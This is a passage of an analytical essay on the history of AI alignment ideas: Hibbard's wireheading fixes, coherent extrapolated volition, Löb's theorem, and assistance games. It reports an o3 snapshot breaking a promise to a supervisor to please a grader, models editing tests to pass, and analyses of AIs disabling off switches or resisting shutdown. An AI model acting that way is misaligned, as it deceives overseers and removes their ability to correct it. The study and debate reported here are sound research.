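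### Rewarding the thing itself

Hibbard made his most careful attempt in a paper he submitted in 2011 and published in 2012. By then Ring and Orseau had argued that a reward-driven agent able to alter its own observations would do so to give itself the maximum score forever. Researchers call this wireheading, after rats that neglected food to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

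Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed defining the agent's goal in two steps. The agent first learns a world model, a mathematical description of how its surroundings respond to its actions. Its utility then depends on the state of the world according to that model, rather than on its sensor readings. Hibbard used his own dogs as an example. He couldn't see or hear them but believed they were resting happily in the kitchen. Because he cared about their happiness, he would avoid any delusion that stopped him from knowing how they were.

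One of his two worked examples amounts to a betting game. A switch keeps its position for four steps and then resets at random. At each step the agent bets on the next position and earns one point if it is right. An agent that watches the switch can be sure of three bets in four and has to guess the other, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.875 points per bet. The agent can also feed itself false readings, but then it loses track of the switch.

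| The agent earns a point when its bet matches | Average if it watches the switch | Average if it fakes the readings |
|---|---|---|
| the reading | 0.875 | 1.0 |
| the switch, according to its world model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Hibbard calculated the bottom row, in which the agent does best by continuing to observe the world. The top row follows from the same rules, since an agent that controls the reading can always make it match the bet. The rows differ only in whether the goal refers to the signal or to the thing itself, so Hibbard had accepted the distinction behind Yudkowsky's objection and expressed it mathematically.

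Hibbard acknowledges the paper's limits. It offers two examples but no general proof, and an agent that had already learned an accurate model of a fully predictable world would not need to keep looking. In the closing discussion, Hibbard warns that "there can be no guarantee" that an agent will behave as expected.

The biggest gap is in how the goal is connected to the agent's world model. The designer supplies a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent looks for something in its model that fits. Hibbard assumed that algorithms for this would exist. But finding the part of a learned model that corresponds to "a happy person" is the tank problem again, so the paper deals with wireheading but leaves the smiling-faces problem unsolved. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard still called model-based utility functions "the ethical choice for advanced AI designs",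 though he conceded that errors in the agent's model would become errors in its goal.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gave a counterexample to the broader idea that basing utility on the state of the world prevents self-delusion. Such a utility function can still favor self-delusion if the state it values most is one in which the agent's reward reading stays permanently at the maximum. Hibbard replied privately that his functions were different in spirit. He may well have been right, but the formalism alone doesn't prevent self-delusion, so the designer still has to choose a function that doesn't value it.

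### A test on real models

Nobody has built any of Hibbard's designs, but developers do train language models with rewards from a grader, an automated process that scores the model's output. The score is a sign of good work, just as a smile is a sign of happiness. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will score highly. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, nobody can tell from watching the model which of these it has learned.

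In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell the two possibilities apart. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. They taught one copy that OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones, and taught the other the reverse. Since the choice doesn't affect how the code runs, any difference in which marks the copies use shows whose preference the model follows. The documents described only what each party liked, so the model had no examples of AI behaviour to imitate.

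To check the method, the researchers first trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, although the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to four snapshots from a version of OpenAI's o3 training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later snapshots sided more with the grader against every other party. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the results changed little.

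A further experiment tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a task that it could finish only by using that tool. An early snapshot broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late snapshot, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

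Despite the 87%, the documents did not teach the late snapshot to lie, because it broke its promise about that often before it saw any of them. Its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Its good conduct in that condition seems to have depended largely on what it expected to score well.

This is one training run, tested mostly on short programming tasks, and Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents extensively before the method worked reliably. The snapshots also lacked the safety training that a released model gets. Results differed a good deal between models. The team tested two models that had learned to cheat at coding by editing the tests, and compared them with the originals. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in the Chinese model Kimi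 K2.5.

Even so, it is the best evidence so far that Yudkowsky was right about signals. Hibbard expected intelligence to protect the AI from being fooled, but this model wasn't fooled. It had learned both what the leadership wanted and what the grader rewarded, and more training with rewards made it more likely to choose the latter. The flattering system described in *Corrigibility Transformation* is even closer to Hibbard's plan, since its reward was people's approval.

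### What language models changed

The molecular faces have done less well as a prediction. Language models usually draw the boundaries of words like "happy" where people draw them.

Matthew Barnett based a criticism of MIRI on this in October 2023. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) claimed that MIRI's researchers had expected it to be hard to get human values into a usable form, meaning a function that people could consult about whether an outcome is good. He did not claim they had expected AI never to understand those values. He thought OpenAI's GPT-4 could already answer such questions about as well as an average person, so MIRI should conclude that alignment is somewhat easier than it had thought. His evidence included a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares discussed the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods a room after Mickey Mouse tells it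 to fill a cauldron. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

MIRI's side replied that knowing human values is different from pursuing them. Soares said that, as he remembered it, people had always expected an AI to work out what humans value by reading and observing, and that "the hard bit is in making it care." His colleague Rob Bensinger conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted such good language ability so early, and called it "an update to some of our models of AI."

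Barnett has a good case about the history, at least as far as Hibbard is concerned. *Magical Categories* states that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", that is, of conveying the boundaries of categories like "good", and that solving it requires more than learning from human-labelled examples. AI systems have since learned a great many of those boundaries by predicting ordinary text. That also partly vindicates Hibbard's remark about human consensus, though not his plan to start from labelled faces and voices.

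But the same post also describes the AI that wires faces into smiles, and that AI has a perfect concept of a smile. Yudkowsky had described both problems, and progress on one doesn't remove the other. In a transcript that Højmark and colleagues say they picked for effect, the late o3 snapshot writes that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It considers admitting that it can't do the task, but reasons that the grader would mark this as a fail, so it makes the promise and breaks it.

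It is also uncertain whether a function good enough to consult is good enough to maximise. People mostly ask GPT-4 about situations that resemble ones in its training data. A powerful AI searching for the highest-scoring outcome would consider many that don't resemble that data, and it would favour any that the function overrates. No one, including Barnett, has yet produced evidence that covers these cases.

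A year later, Barnett stood by his argument but thought he had worded it carelessly. He restated it as a claim about behaviour, saying that many people around 2015 expected AI to follow a flawed goal rigidly to its logical extreme, whereas today's models usually do what the user meant. That is true of most everyday use, but the o3 snapshots show that it can stop being true when the reward and the user's wishes conflict.

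Hibbard himself replaced his 2001 design within three years. The 2004 version is untested, but the reward-seeking results count against using agreement as a reward. The 2012 proposal holds up in a narrower form. It can prevent wireheading if the designer picks the right utility function and the agent correctly matches it to the world. Hibbard was most confident in 2001, when he had the least evidence, and he became less confident as his mathematics improved.

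## Coherent extrapolated volition and the plan for a small team to build it (2004 to 2024)

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (May 2004) replaced the theory in *Creating Friendly AI*. It proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and should act where those wishes agree. The paper did not explain how to build such an AI. The Singularity Institute hoped to build it with a small team that would solve the theoretical problems before anyone else built something dangerous.

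### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Fred chooses box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

Working out what a person would want sometimes takes more than correcting their facts. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect other people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. A less hateful Fred would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. The AI would model each person's mind in detail and work out what they would want if they knew more, had more time to think, and were more like the person they wish they were. It would also model people growing up together,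 since nobody forms their values "alone in a padded cell".

The AI then looks for agreement. In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Chloe share an empty plot of land and a marsh full of mosquitoes.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray the marsh? (today) | Yes | Yes | No, it costs too much |
| Spray the marsh? (if they knew it would poison their well) | No | No | No |
| Use of the plot (today) | Football pitch | Orchard | Leave it wild |
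| Use of the plot (after learning and thinking more) | Football pitch | Orchard | Leave it wild |

The AI would stop the spraying, although two of the three are asking for it. It would leave the three to argue about the plot themselves.

Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky wrote that a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. He gave no formula, but if strength were multiplied by numbers, a minority that cared seven times as much per person would win by 70 to 60. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that is a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but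 a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

When people's wishes are too unpredictable or self-contradictory, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. The procedure is only a starting point, which Yudkowsky called an initial dynamic. Its first task is to find out what humanity would like to replace it with, which might be a better procedure, a legislature or no AI at all. The programmers therefore don't have to get it exactly right, only right enough for the replacement to be an improvement.

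### Obsolete in two days

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* opens by saying that it should not become "dreadfully obsolete until late June", when its author planned to have an unexpected insight. A note in brackets adds that it actually took two days.

Yudkowsky realised that he had confused a procedure for choosing humanity's future with a pleasant future to live in. The rules about strength of feeling and about favouring "no" belonged to the second. In the starting procedure, they could make it too hard to get rid of the programmers' first attempt, because people would have to compromise even about whether to go on compromising. He therefore made these rules something humanity might choose later. He left the old text in to show that he was still working on the idea, and said that he might scrap it entirely in 2005.

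He was very candid about the goal. He admitted that the problems he was still working on might be impossible or ill-defined, and wrote, "I don't intend to trust any design until I see that it works".

Yudkowsky hedged less elsewhere. He divided Friendly AI into three problems: keeping an AI's goal stable while it rewrites itself, choosing a good goal, and finding a framework for a stable goal that doesn't wipe out humanity. He considered the third the hard part and called the first "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", though MIRI later spent years on it. He also wrote that competitors' plans "would fail even if they succeeded".

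### Would the wishes agree?

Yudkowsky had reason to expect some agreement, since many disputes rest on factual mistakes or hasty thinking, which extrapolation should remove. He also reused his 2001 argument about motives cancelling out, with hatred in place of selfishness, and still had no data for it. When he guessed that most people wish they were better, he called his own evidence "worthless reasoning".

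In his 2005 critique, Hibbard doubted that the procedure would converge, because any prediction of what people would come to want covers a range of possible futures, and there may be no single collective wish that holds across all of them. Yudkowsky had planned for the AI to shut down harmlessly in that case. Hibbard's stronger objection was that a shutdown would not prevent somebody else from building a superintelligence by another method. Yudkowsky himself said that others were already trying to build one, so even a harmless shutdown might leave the world in danger.

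The programmers could try again with another definition of what people "want". Yudkowsky would have allowed them about three attempts, because choosing freely among many definitions would let them pick the future they liked. His later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, is firmer. If humanity agrees about not being killed by a runaway AI but disagrees about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the killing and not interfere with the toppings. If the AI finds no agreement even about the killing, the programmers have probably chosen a silly way to interpret people's wishes. That seems right for such an extreme case, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because every failure counts against the programmers' version of the procedure rather than the idea itself.

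*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the picture underlying coherent extrapolated volition because it makes all moral disagreement look like the result of misunderstanding, too little thinking or impulses that our better selves would disown. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) had already defended the idea against a stronger version of this objection. It argued that an aligned AI need not bring about complete agreement, since people already live with different preferences without fighting over them.

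This works for pizza and for the empty plot, but not for a dispute in which leaving people alone amounts to taking a side. Yudkowsky gives the example of a majority who would let the owner of a computer create conscious beings on it and torture them, and a minority who would find this monstrous. An AI that stayed out of the dispute would allow the torture. Yudkowsky thought such a majority was "a real possibility".

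### The answer depends on the procedure

Philosophers had been working on a similar idea for decades. Ideal advisor theories hold that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would advise. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013) examines whether four objections that the philosopher David Sobel raised against these theories in 1994 also apply to Yudkowsky's proposal.

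Sobel's first objection is that a person's informed opinions would change over time, so there are many advisors, who may disagree. His second is that an advisor may have to live certain lives to judge them, but living one may spoil the advisor's judgement of the next. The advisor could live each life with no memory of the others and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel's third objection is that the sudden flood of memories might distort the advisor's judgement or drive the advisor mad. His fourth is that an advisor used to near-perfection might conclude that a person living an ordinary life would be better off dead.

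The article proposes a parliament in which the AI would simulate many versions of a person, each developed along a different path, and let them vote and trade. This avoids three of the objections, because it combines the many voices and nobody has to live every life, but the objection about being better off dead remains. A reader replied that that objection comes from a known human inconsistency, in which losses feel two to two and a half times as bad as equal gains feel good, and that the AI would have to correct this anyway to make sense of anyone's preferences.

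The article also fairly points out, in Yudkowsky's defence, that a philosopher's definition of the good has to give the right answer in every case, whereas an AI needs only a decent estimate. But the parliament moves the difficulty to the choice of members. If most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane, then most members picked at random would be insane.

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) criticizes the shared foundation, the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealized version of them would value. Carlsmith had been inclined to accept this view, but he found problems of circularity, indeterminacy and what he calls passivity. He concluded that without strong factual assumptions, it can't provide the authoritative standard that some people want from it.

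Circularity arises because somebody has to decide which changes count as improvements, and that decision already involves values. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, writing that you can't define wisdom as whatever you would call wisdom if you were wiser. His solution was to begin with changes that seem less controversial, such as more knowledge, and let the improved person choose the next definition. This starts the process but doesn't ensure that different starting points lead to the same place, which is the problem of indeterminacy. Yudkowsky allowed that there might be several end points, each best by its own standard, and accepted this ("okay. Whatever") provided that all of them were nice places to live.

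Carlsmith's complaint about passivity is that people can't forever try to approximate the self they would become under ideal conditions, and at some point have to create themselves. Yudkowsky again made a similar point in the 2004 document. He thought it unlikely that there was one grand moral theory for everyone to find, so people would have to decide some questions themselves and could not get the answers by consulting their own volitions. If so, some of what the AI is supposed to predict may not exist until people make up their minds.

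### Whose wishes count?

Yudkowsky would include everyone alive in the extrapolation. To explain why, he imagined cautious al-Qaeda programmers asking what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building the same kind of AI. They would like to tell him to follow the Qur'an, but he would ignore them. The best advice he might accept is to include the whole world rather than trust his present opinions or his own group. Yudkowsky argued that the al-Qaeda programmers should then follow that advice themselves.

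This leaves out animals and the dead. Arbital argues that the living could still decide to include them later if that turned out to be right, whereas programmers who included them at the start might make a mistake permanent. The living are also an obvious group for people to agree on without long negotiations. A commenter on the page objected that others might want to weight people by their present influence, or to count future generations, and that none of these options stands out enough to end the argument. Equal votes would also sharply reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, which seems unlikely to win their cooperation.

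Another concern is that the majority might permit torture. Yudkowsky refused to rule this out with a bill of rights, because he expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He suggested instead that a Last Judge might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He recognized that the judge might reject a good future, since an American of 1800 shown the year 2000 might have said no, and even a very good future would contain things that horrify us.

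Arbital's version adds a vote based on the extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to the project. If the vote goes against the result, the AI tries again without the parts of humanity that would ignore everyone else's wishes if they had the power. The vote might well prevent a disaster, but it gives the project's contributors a veto that nobody else has.

Thomas Cederborg found a worse problem in one way of combining wishes, a version of the parliament in which a lottery makes one member dictator if the members can't agree. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and the hell they would create is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For everybody else, the lottery is worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. That is worse than a future worth nothing, so the 1% could demand everything in exchange for not creating that hell.

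Yudkowsky added a note in 2023 agreeing with Cederborg. He wrote that anyone who might miss this point, "potentially including Eliezer", was not reliably clever enough to implement the theory, and that it "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans" to try in any case, even with a long time to deliberate.

*Position* (2026) returns to the idea of a bill of rights. It points out that an AI of Yudkowsky's kind would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity would approve of some kindly deception. It proposes that AI meet minimum standards of accuracy, honesty and competence and follow predictable rules, whatever people's extrapolated wishes turn out to be, on the grounds that almost any set of goals depends on these. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats Yudkowsky's theory as a precursor but doesn't assume that human flourishing has one coherent end point. It also assumes that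 many different actors will build and use AI for many purposes, whereas Yudkowsky was writing about a single machine that would shape the whole future.

### The plan, and a theorem in its way

In 2004 the Institute planned to raise the money, find the people, solve the technical problems and launch a superintelligence before anyone else did. Hibbard found it hard to imagine the Institute beating Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense. Even if it did, he expected the government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison, as he said had happened to George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977. He was right that the Institute would not win, so his prediction about the government has not been tested.

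Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a more basic objection in 2012. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1* records his view that complex plans usually fail when people can't test them and learn from the results. Under this plan, a small group would place "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory" without an experiment first.

To make up for the lack of experiments, the Institute planned, according to Hibbard, to build an AI together with a mathematical proof that the AI's main goal would survive every change the AI made to itself. Hibbard warned in 2005 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem might prevent this. His argument relied on a claim by the physicist Roger Penrose about the limits of machines, which most logicians reject, but he was right to see the theorem as a possible obstacle.

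Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It plans to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor will think of things the original AI can't. It needs a general principle that any action the successor proves safe really is safe.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules out this principle. For any set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and any statement S, if the axioms prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", they also prove S. If S is "opening the dam is safe", an AI that could prove the principle for this action could also prove that opening the dam is safe, without having looked at the dam. The same would be true of every other action, including the disastrous ones.

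The theorem follows from Gödel's work. Suppose the axioms prove that if there is a proof of S, then S is true. Now add the assumption that S is false. The enlarged set then proves that the original axioms don't prove S, which is equivalent to proving that the enlarged set contains no contradiction. Gödel showed that a set of axioms can prove its own consistency only if it is contradictory. So assuming S is false leads to a contradiction, which means the original axioms prove S.

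The AI can get round this by giving its successor weaker axioms, which it can prove reliable from its own. But the successor then has to do the same. An AI that started with 100 extra axioms, each stating that the system below it is reliable, could approve 100 generations before it ran out, which makes this a poor basis for a machine meant to improve itself indefinitely.

MIRI's agent foundations agenda of 2014 listed this as an open problem. Its researchers found constructions that avoid the obstacle in restricted settings, and they made more progress by replacing certainty with probability. A 2013 paper by Christiano, Yudkowsky and others showed that a system can, in principle, assign sensible probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, if it tolerates arbitrarily small errors. In 2016 MIRI researchers described logical induction, a procedure that estimates how likely mathematical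 statements are before anyone has proved them, and that learns to rely on its own later estimates. But logical induction needs far too much computing to be practical, and it produces beliefs, not an agent that can safely design its successor. The general problem stayed open, so "relatively straightforward" was badly wrong for the kind of AI the Institute had in mind.

The solution may not be needed, because the obstacle arises for an AI that requires proof. Developers of today's neural networks have no proof that a new model is safe. They test it and release it if the results seem good enough. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out this approach, though it gives much weaker assurance than MIRI wanted.

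### From humanity's wishes to one limited task

By about 2016, Yudkowsky had a more modest proposal for the first powerful AI. Arbital calls it a Task AGI, a system as capable as a person across many fields that carries out a limited job for its operators rather than pursuing an open-ended mission of its own. The job would be a "pivotal act", something large enough to remove the immediate danger from other AI projects. A second AI, built when there was more time, would implement coherent extrapolated volition.

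Arbital's reasons are mostly about difficulty. An AI that pursues humanity's volition has to act on its own indefinitely, and its goal refers back to itself. Even phrases like "know more" involve hidden value judgements, so the programmers might first have to build an AI that can learn what they mean by them. Getting all this right on the first attempt "seems improbable", and with 20 years or less to go, a limited task looked wiser. This is a large retreat from the 2004 plan to make humanity's volition the first superintelligence's goal. It also leaves a small group to decide on the pivotal act, a decision that the original theory was meant to take away from programmers.

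MIRI's public updates record a further retreat. In 2018 it announced that it had begun new lines of research and would keep most of the results private by default. At the end of 2020 it reported that this work had not gone well enough to remain its main effort and that it was looking for another strategy. By January 2024 MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It put policy and public communication ahead of technical work, and hoped to persuade governments to agree on an international halt to the development of AI smarter than people.

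### Did the plan fail gracefully?

Richard Ngo, who has worked on alignment at DeepMind and OpenAI, published a history of the field in 2026. He praised the clarity of its early years and argued that later researchers had done more to speed AI up than to make it safe. Wei Dai, a cryptography pioneer and longtime participant in these debates, thought Ngo was too generous to the early years. MIRI had spent years planning to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher, which Dai saw as an example of how bad people are at strategy, MIRI included. He added that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, the money would have gone towards this attempt.

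Ngo asked Dai how he knew that MIRI still had the plan in 2016. Dai replied that MIRI had stated it around 2013 and that he could find no clear retraction until much later. He added that some time after 2016 a former researcher had told him about efforts to recruit people for a serious push towards building AI. He also noted that by then the goal was shifting from humanity's volition to a limited task. Another reader found the story hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's later remark in an interview that he had done his crying in 2015. Dai's evidence makes it plausible that some version of the plan survived, but it rests partly on one person's recollection and partly on the lack of a retraction, and MIRI might have dropped the plan without announcing it.

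Ngo's main defence, which doesn't depend on the date, was that the plan was built to fail gracefully because its first step was to understand agents in theory, rather than to spend money and computing power on systems that nobody understood. If the theory had succeeded, MIRI would have known much more about agents and could have changed its strategy accordingly.

He is right about the failure that happened. The theory remained unfinished and MIRI built no superintelligence. But the defence covers only a failure at the first step. Had the mathematics worked, a handful of people would have had to decide whose wishes count and how to combine them. The whole future would have depended on their answers, and Yudkowsky now doubts that he could have been trusted to spot a fatal flaw in one of those answers. The Institute's influence also extended beyond mathematics. Ngo recounts in his own history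 that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel at an event the Institute helped to host, and that Yudkowsky's endorsement mattered to Thiel.

Some people who did the early mathematics claim less for it than Ngo does. One contributed the main idea behind a result about programs that can read each other's code. If two such programs both follow the rule "cooperate if you can prove that the other will cooperate", they will both cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, the same theorem that stops an AI from trusting its successor. The contributor still loves the subject, but sees little connection between it and the alignment of the AI that companies are now building. Another participant in the discussion thought that intelligence is too complicated for theories as clean as those of physics. Ngo replied that physics must have looked hopelessly messy before Newton,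 and another commenter added that very few people have seriously tried to find such a theory. These are reasons for some people to keep looking for such a theory, but not reasons to expect one soon.

Yudkowsky later replaced coherent extrapolated volition as the goal for a first superintelligence. It remains untested as a goal for a later, better understood machine, and his 2023 note suggests that he would not want ordinary humans to test it. MIRI abandoned the plan to solve the theory first. The theorems still hold, but they solved only parts of a problem that Yudkowsky had expected to be fairly easy. He had warned mainly about the goal, and critics did find most of the faults he feared in it. He had warned much less about the mathematics or about whether a small team could finish in time.

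## Assistance games (2016): an AI uncertain about what people want

While MIRI was scaling back its plans, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley was working on an idea close to external reference semantics. That proposal, from Creating Friendly AI, was that an AI should treat its goal as a guess. The Berkeley group expressed their idea as a mathematical game and proved that, in a simple case, an AI unsure of what people want has a reason to let them switch it off.

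### One score, and only one player knows the rules

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches someone act and infers what reward they are pursuing. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, saw two problems with using it for alignment. First, a robot that watches people get coffee in the morning would learn to want coffee for itself, when it should want to help them get it. Second, watching is a poor way to learn, because a person who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the backup supplies are.

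The 2016 paper describes a game in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same score, which depends on what the human wants. Only the human knows what that is. The robot starts with a prior, a probability for each thing the human might want, and updates it as the human acts. Because they share a score, the robot has a reason to learn what the human wants, and the human has a reason to teach it. Researchers now call these assistance games.

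In one of the paper's examples, a human makes two office supplies, choosing between paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 points to the human and a staple 0.49. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips. The robot would probably conclude that she much prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 45.9 points. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02 points, but a robot that allows for the possibility that she is teaching it will make 50 of each, worth 50 points.

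### Why an uncertain robot keeps its off switch

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues applied the idea to shutdown. The robot has a plan that may be good or bad for the human. It can carry out the plan without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her the plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

"The Off-Switch Game" proves that if the human always chooses correctly, a robot that waits for her decision never does worse than one that acts immediately or switches itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad for her. She will stop the plan only if it is bad for her, and in that case the robot doesn't want to carry it out either. This result improved on the work of Soares and colleagues, who had at best made an agent indifferent to its off switch.

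Real people make mistakes, so a robot should sometimes ignore their instructions. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. A simplified version of the game shows how much human error the robot will tolerate. Suppose the robot's plan is worth +10 points with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, and the human misjudges it with probability *e*.

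- If the robot acts at once, it expects 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 10(2*p* − 1).
- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it waits, a good plan goes ahead with probability *p*(1 − *e*) and a bad one with probability (1 − *p*)*e*, so it expects 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10(*p* − *e*).

Waiting beats acting only if *p* − *e* > 2*p* − 1, which simplifies to *e* < 1 − *p*. So the robot defers only to a person who is less likely to be wrong than the robot believes itself to be.

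| How sure the robot is that the plan is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting for someone wrong 5% of the time | Deferring wins if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1% |

In the bottom row, the robot does better to disable its off switch than to listen to a person who is right 95% of the time. That is sensible if the plan really has a 99% chance of being good. But the robot makes the same calculation when its 99% comes from a bad model of what the person wants, and then she can't stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that an agent "overconfident in its utility evaluations will be difficult to correct".

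Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything. In the paper, a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies produces less value for its owner, and the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

### "Provably beneficial"

Russell brought the idea to a wide audience in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposed that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. Russell wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that this uncertainty is crucial to building "AI systems of arbitrary intelligence that are provably beneficial to humans".

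Read literally, the sentence means that uncertainty is necessary for such systems, not that it is enough, but it does assume that people can build them. The off-switch theorem covers a single decision by one robot with one human, so it is far from a proof about arbitrary intelligence. Berkeley Science Review's *provably beneficial artificial intelligence* (2020) pointed out that there is almost no agreed definition of "beneficial" for a whole society, so it is also unclear what such a proof would have to establish.

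Russell did state conditions. In the slides for a talk, *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2017) wrote that the human "knows" (his quotation marks) the value function and usually acts according to it. *The Off-Switch Game* was more modest. It called systems of this kind "a promising area for research" and left for future work decisions over time and what happens when the robot's model is wrong. The technical work was therefore fairly well calibrated, but the slogan "provably beneficial" was not, because it sounds like a finished result. A reader who saw only the slogan would not learn that the proof depends on how well people know and follow their own preferences.

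### When the AI has nothing left to learn

"The Off-Switch Game" ends by acknowledging that, in its model, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision about the switch. If the robot had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

The numbers above show why. With a 60% chance that the plan is good and a human who is wrong 5% of the time, waiting is worth 5.5 points. If the robot could instead disable the switch and study people until it knew for certain whether the plan was good, it would carry out only good plans, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. Disabling the switch is better if the study reduces that value by less than half a point. If the human were never wrong, waiting would also be worth 6 points, so the robot would gain nothing by disabling the switch.

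Arbital's page on *updated deference* turned this into a general objection, usually called the problem of fully updated deference. An AI defers because people know something about its goal that it doesn't, so once it has learned all it can from them, it no longer has that reason to defer. A capable AI will also foresee this, and if it expects to know enough later to run things itself, it has a reason to prevent people from shutting it down now. Yudkowsky had noticed part of this problem in *Creating Friendly AI*.

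This matters little if the AI learns the right goal, but it is a problem if the AI learns as much as it can and is still wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI whose designers tried to make it serve human preferences and only partly succeeded. Its actual goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. While it is unsure of the colour, it needs people to tell it. It asks, they say red, and it then kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

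Arbital considers two ways to keep the AI permanently unsure of its goal and finds that both fail. If the AI believes that it can't learn about its goal from human behaviour, it learns nothing from a person reaching for the switch and has no reason to defer. If it has doubts that no evidence could resolve, it will average over the possibilities and act as though it had a single fixed goal. The page leaves open one line of research, on an AI that expects its own reasoning about its goal to go wrong however much evidence it takes in, but offers no working example.

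### Two ways to get people wrong

Russell and others in his group had already found something similar. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. They prove that always obeying is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise the robot can do better by working out what the human wants. As it learns more, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that it would have chosen anyway. This is very close to fully updated deference, except that Milli and colleagues present it first as an advantage.

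They then simulated what happens when the robot's model is wrong. The simulated human cared about ten features of each action. A robot whose model left out some of these features disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that blindly followed orders. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still did better than a blindly obedient one. This suggests including too many features that people might care about in the robot's model rather than too few.

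Milli and colleagues also proposed a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and checks how often its model can explain them. If the model often fails, the robot keeps obeying. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), written with MIRI's support, was more critical. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) In Carey's example, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which. In 10% of games, a programmer has made a sign error, so the AI thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so nothing the human tells the AI about her preferences can make it choose the safe action.

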